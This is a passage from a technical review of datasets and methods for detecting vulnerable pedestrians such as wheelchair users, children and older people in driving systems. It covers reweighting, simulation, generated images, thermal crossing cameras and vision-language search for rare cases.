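*Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (Sharma, Hade and Tian, 2024) presents BGVP, a dataset of 2,000 images taken mainly from the web. It has boxes for 1,646 children, 942 people with disabilities, 815 older people and 2,529 others, so it shows far more individuals than PMMA.

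YOLOX, the best of Sharma and colleagues' five detectors, had an AP of 68.0 for people with disabilities, 56.4 for children, 52.4 for older people and 47.8 for everyone else. These figures average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so they are lower than scores at 0.5 alone. Sharma and colleagues think wheelchairs and canes helped detection because they have regular shapes. In PMMA, canes hindered detection, perhaps because web photographs usually show them larger.

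Age was harder to define. The first author classified people as elderly if they looked 50 or older, and some detectors often labelled these people as non-vulnerable. As with canes, this is mostly a disagreement about the category, and it is weak evidence that the detector missed the person.

Web photographs also differ from a car's view. Photographers usually centre their subject and stand close to it. Half of BGVP's images are no larger than about 600 by 408 pixels. The annotators left out people too small to classify, so a detector trained only on BGVP learns to treat distant pedestrians as background. The test set has only 196 images, which show about 90 people with disabilities if the mix is the same as in the whole dataset.

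Privacy makes it harder to replace these images with recordings of real wheelchair users in traffic. Few people in any one neighbourhood have a visible disability, so neighbours may recognise them even if their faces are blurred. PMMA avoids this problem by using footage of consenting volunteers, which is also why its scenes are staged.

Combining image collections can introduce new errors. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* was going to include PMMA images but removed 75 of them because reviewers had judged the wheelchairs in them to be powered, while PMMA describes its wheelchairs as self-propelled. The paper's own collection keeps all photographs of the same chair or from the same web page in one set, which reduces the problem of repeated examples.

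### Giving rare groups more weight

Reweighting uses the images a developer already has. During training, an error on a rare class counts for more than an error on a common one. Katare, Noguero and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Road Users*, tested this on nuScenes by dividing 1 by each class's share of the labels:

- Pedestrian: 1 ÷ 21.61% = 4.6
- Cyclist: 1 ÷ 2.46% = 40.7
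- Motorcyclist: 1 ÷ 2.42% = 41.3

For each object, the training error is then:

error = −weight × log(probability the network gave to the correct class)

A mistake on a cyclist therefore counts almost nine times as much as the same mistake on a pedestrian. The team also resampled the data by repeating images of rare classes and removing some images of common ones, and added rotated and mirrored copies.

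The average IoU of ResNet18 rose from 71.3 to 75.6, but the average doesn't show whether the rare classes improved. The 71.3 is the mean of 75.3 for pedestrians, 68.4 for cyclists and 70.2 for motorcyclists, and the paper doesn't break down the 75.6 by class. The average would be the same if only the pedestrian score had risen, from 75.3 to 88.2.

The paper also reports that a vision transformer, a newer type of network, improved from 74.9 to 79.2. That starting score equals the class average the paper gives for a different network, SqueezeNet, and the two also match on a second measure. One of the rows may therefore be mislabeled.

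On Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, average AP rose from 37.4 to 45.2 for the detector CenterPoint and from 49.4 to 51.9 for a second detector, FS3D. AP rose most for pedestrians and motorcyclists and least for cyclists. On the Waymo Open Dataset, the gains were about a point or less, and were again smallest for cyclists.

In a further CenterPoint test, AP fell for every class, from 80 to 77 for cars, from 69 to 63 for pedestrians and from 47 to 45 for cyclists. Katare and colleagues conclude that rare classes need more refined methods. They also cite a study of 17 ways to reduce bias in other decision-making software. Accuracy fell in more than half of the cases in that study.

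The team counted the rarest pedestrians, including children and users of personal mobility devices, but did not score them separately. The study's pedestrian class has exactly as many examples as the "adult" label. By the same formula, an error on a child would count 77 times as much as one on an adult.

A weight this large shows the main weakness of reweighting and resampling, which is that they add no new people. The earlier audit implies that there are about ten wheelchair users among 25,000 people in nuImages. Even if the network sees each of them a thousand times, it still sees only ten people, and it may memorise their clothes and surroundings instead of learning what wheelchair users have in common. Rotating or mirroring the pictures helps a little, but it can't turn a manual wheelchair into a powered one. Reweighting takes little effort and is worth trying for cyclists, because there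 are thousands of them, but it is unlikely to help much with wheelchair users.

### Simulated pedestrians

A simulator can produce as many wheelchair users as a developer wants and label them automatically. *DiverSim* (Iñiguez de Gordoa, Hormaetxea and colleagues, 2025) presents one built with the Unreal Engine 5 game engine. Users set the weather, the light and the proportions of people with different mobility aids. The simulator also reproduces fisheye cameras, the wide-angle type many driver-assistance systems use.

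The team tested YOLOv5s, a detector trained on COCO's everyday photographs, on 1,000 simulated images of a crosswalk in sunny weather. The table shows its recall, the share of people it found, excluding the smallest bounding boxes.

| Mobility aid | Recall |
|---|---|
| White cane | 74.2% |
| Crutches | 72.5% |
| None | 70.9% |
| Walking stick | 68.8% |
| Wheelchair | 51.3% |

The detector missed almost half of the wheelchair users, compared with 29% of people without a mobility aid. Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues suggest this is because wheelchair users are scarce in the training data and differ from other pedestrians in height and posture.

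PMMA and BGVP provide some evidence for the first cause. After training on many examples, detectors scored higher on wheelchair users than on people without an aid, so a seated posture is evidently not hard to detect in itself. The comparison between the three projects is weak because they used different images, and because AP in PMMA and BGVP also depends on choosing the right category. For stronger evidence, a developer could train one detector with PMMA's images and an identical one without them, then test both on wheelchair users filmed from a car. DiverSim could also show seated and standing people of the same height in pixels, which would separate the effects of size and posture.

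Simulated images can mislead because they differ from real ones. In DiverSim, 40.5% of YOLOv5s's detections were correct, a poor result for a sunny crosswalk, so the detector may have had trouble with simulated scenes in general. The recall figures are therefore better for comparing groups than for estimating how many real wheelchair users a car would miss. Simulated data can also be as repetitive as a staged recording if the simulator has only a few body models and movements.

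The team tested the detector on these images but did not train it on them, so they have used DiverSim to show a possible gap but not yet to fill it. Training on artificial fog brought only a small gain, which suggests that training on these images may also help only a little.

### Adding generated people to real streets

Some newer work alters only part of a real image. *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that inserts virtual pedestrians into real Cityscapes images. Software first places each figure on a pavement or road, clear of cars, trees and other people, and matches the original camera's perspective. The figures still look like computer graphics at this stage, so a neural network learns the look of the real scenes and applies it to them. Because the background stays real, these images differ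 less from real ones than fully simulated images do.

Generated objects can look artificial, however. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that some objects came out unrealistically sharp when an AI image generator added them to nuImages street scenes. These were mostly animals and household items, but the same fault in a generated wheelchair user could lead a detector to rely on sharp edges instead of the wheelchair's appearance, much as blurred faces seem to have misled the model trained on COCO.

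*Enhancing Zero-Shot Pedestrian Attribute Recognition with Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that training with generated images improved the recognition of people's attributes in surveillance pictures. That task involves describing a person the camera has already captured clearly, which is much easier than finding someone small and half hidden in traffic. The result is encouraging for adding age or clothing labels to existing boxes, but it is weak evidence that generated images would help find missed pedestrians.

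### Thermal cameras at the crossing

Another approach is to change the sensor. In *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction*, Ni, Kühnel and Jiang (2025) installed eight thermal cameras on the poles of an intersection and labelled 11,196 images from all four seasons and different times of day. The 12 classes include people with wheelchairs, crutches, white canes, pushchairs and luggage.

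Their detector reached an AP of 89.1, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. That is one point higher than YOLOv8, the standard detector it builds on, scored on the same data. The paper doesn't report separate scores for each class, although people with mobility aids are much rarer in the images than people without them. If AP is a plain average over the 12 classes, a score of zero on one class would require the other 11 to average 97, so a complete failure to detect wheelchair users is unlikely. The detector's score for them could still be well below the average.

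Ni and colleagues used the detector to control a traffic light. They measured how much longer people need to cross and set the maximum extra green time at 6 seconds for people with walking impairments and 8 seconds for blind people. Early versions sometimes ended the extension too soon because the detector briefly failed to detect someone. When the system ended the extension after a single frame without a detection, only 32.3% of people had enough time. Waiting for two such frames in a row raised this to 95.4%. Short lapses in detection were evidently common, and this simple check across successive frames corrected most of them.

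This system protects people without any change to the cars. It could matter most to wheelchair users, whose death rate in road crashes is 36% higher than that of standing pedestrians, according to a US study that Ni and colleagues cite.

Thermal images also protect privacy better than ordinary ones because faces are hard to recognise in them. But the system still records that someone with a visible disability crossed at a certain place and time.

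The team did not compare thermal cameras with ordinary ones, so the results don't show that thermal cameras detect more people. Thermal images have no colour and little texture, and affordable cameras have a resolution of only about 640 by 512 pixels. The images come from cameras on poles at one intersection, so they are of limited use for training a car's detector. The same cameras produced both the training and test images, so the score at another intersection could be much lower.

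### Searching recordings and labelling them automatically

A company with a large fleet may already have thousands of wheelchair users in its recordings, but they are hard to find. If one person in 1,250 uses a wheelchair, as in the part of BDD100K that the audit covered, annotators must box 1,250 people to find one. At seven seconds a box, that takes about 2.4 hours. Finding the 299 wheelchair users needed to show a miss rate below 1% would take more than 700 hours.

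Vision-language models, which connect pictures with words, can shorten this search. Zhang and colleagues describe Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description and has identified wheelchair users. If only one in 20 of its suggestions were right, annotators checking them at the same speed would find 299 wheelchair users in about 12 hours.

*Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) uses a vision-language model to select training examples. The method describes the objects in a dataset and picks out those that differ most from the rest. The paper counts pedestrians among the common objects that datasets already cover well, so the method could miss a wheelchair user if the model's description mentions only a pedestrian and not the wheelchair.

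Software can also draw the labels. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) reports that a vision-language model can considerably reduce labelling time and improve label quality. Its results are for vehicles, whose size can be inferred from their make and model, a shortcut that isn't available for people.

Automatic labels are less reliable for rare classes, but rarity is only part of the reason. Griffin and colleagues found that the number of automatic boxes matched the number of human ones well for BDD100K's five most common classes and less well for its five rarest. Yet some detectors trained on automatic labels were better at detecting buses and trains, both rare classes, than those trained on human labels. "Bus" and "train" have obvious meanings, while "rider", which some models never labelled, could refer to someone on a bicycle, a horse or a train.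 Developers should therefore try several descriptions for each group, such as "person sitting in a wheelchair" and "person being pushed in a wheelchair".

The main weakness of automatic search is that it finds the people current models already recognise. A test set built this way would contain few wheelchair users in the dark or behind parked cars, so a detector's score on it would be too high. Nexar's pedestrian test may have the same bias. Developers can measure this bias by having people check a random sample of the recordings. If annotators find ten wheelchair users in the sample and the search found only six of them, the search is missing roughly 40%. The four it missed show what kind of examples to look for next.
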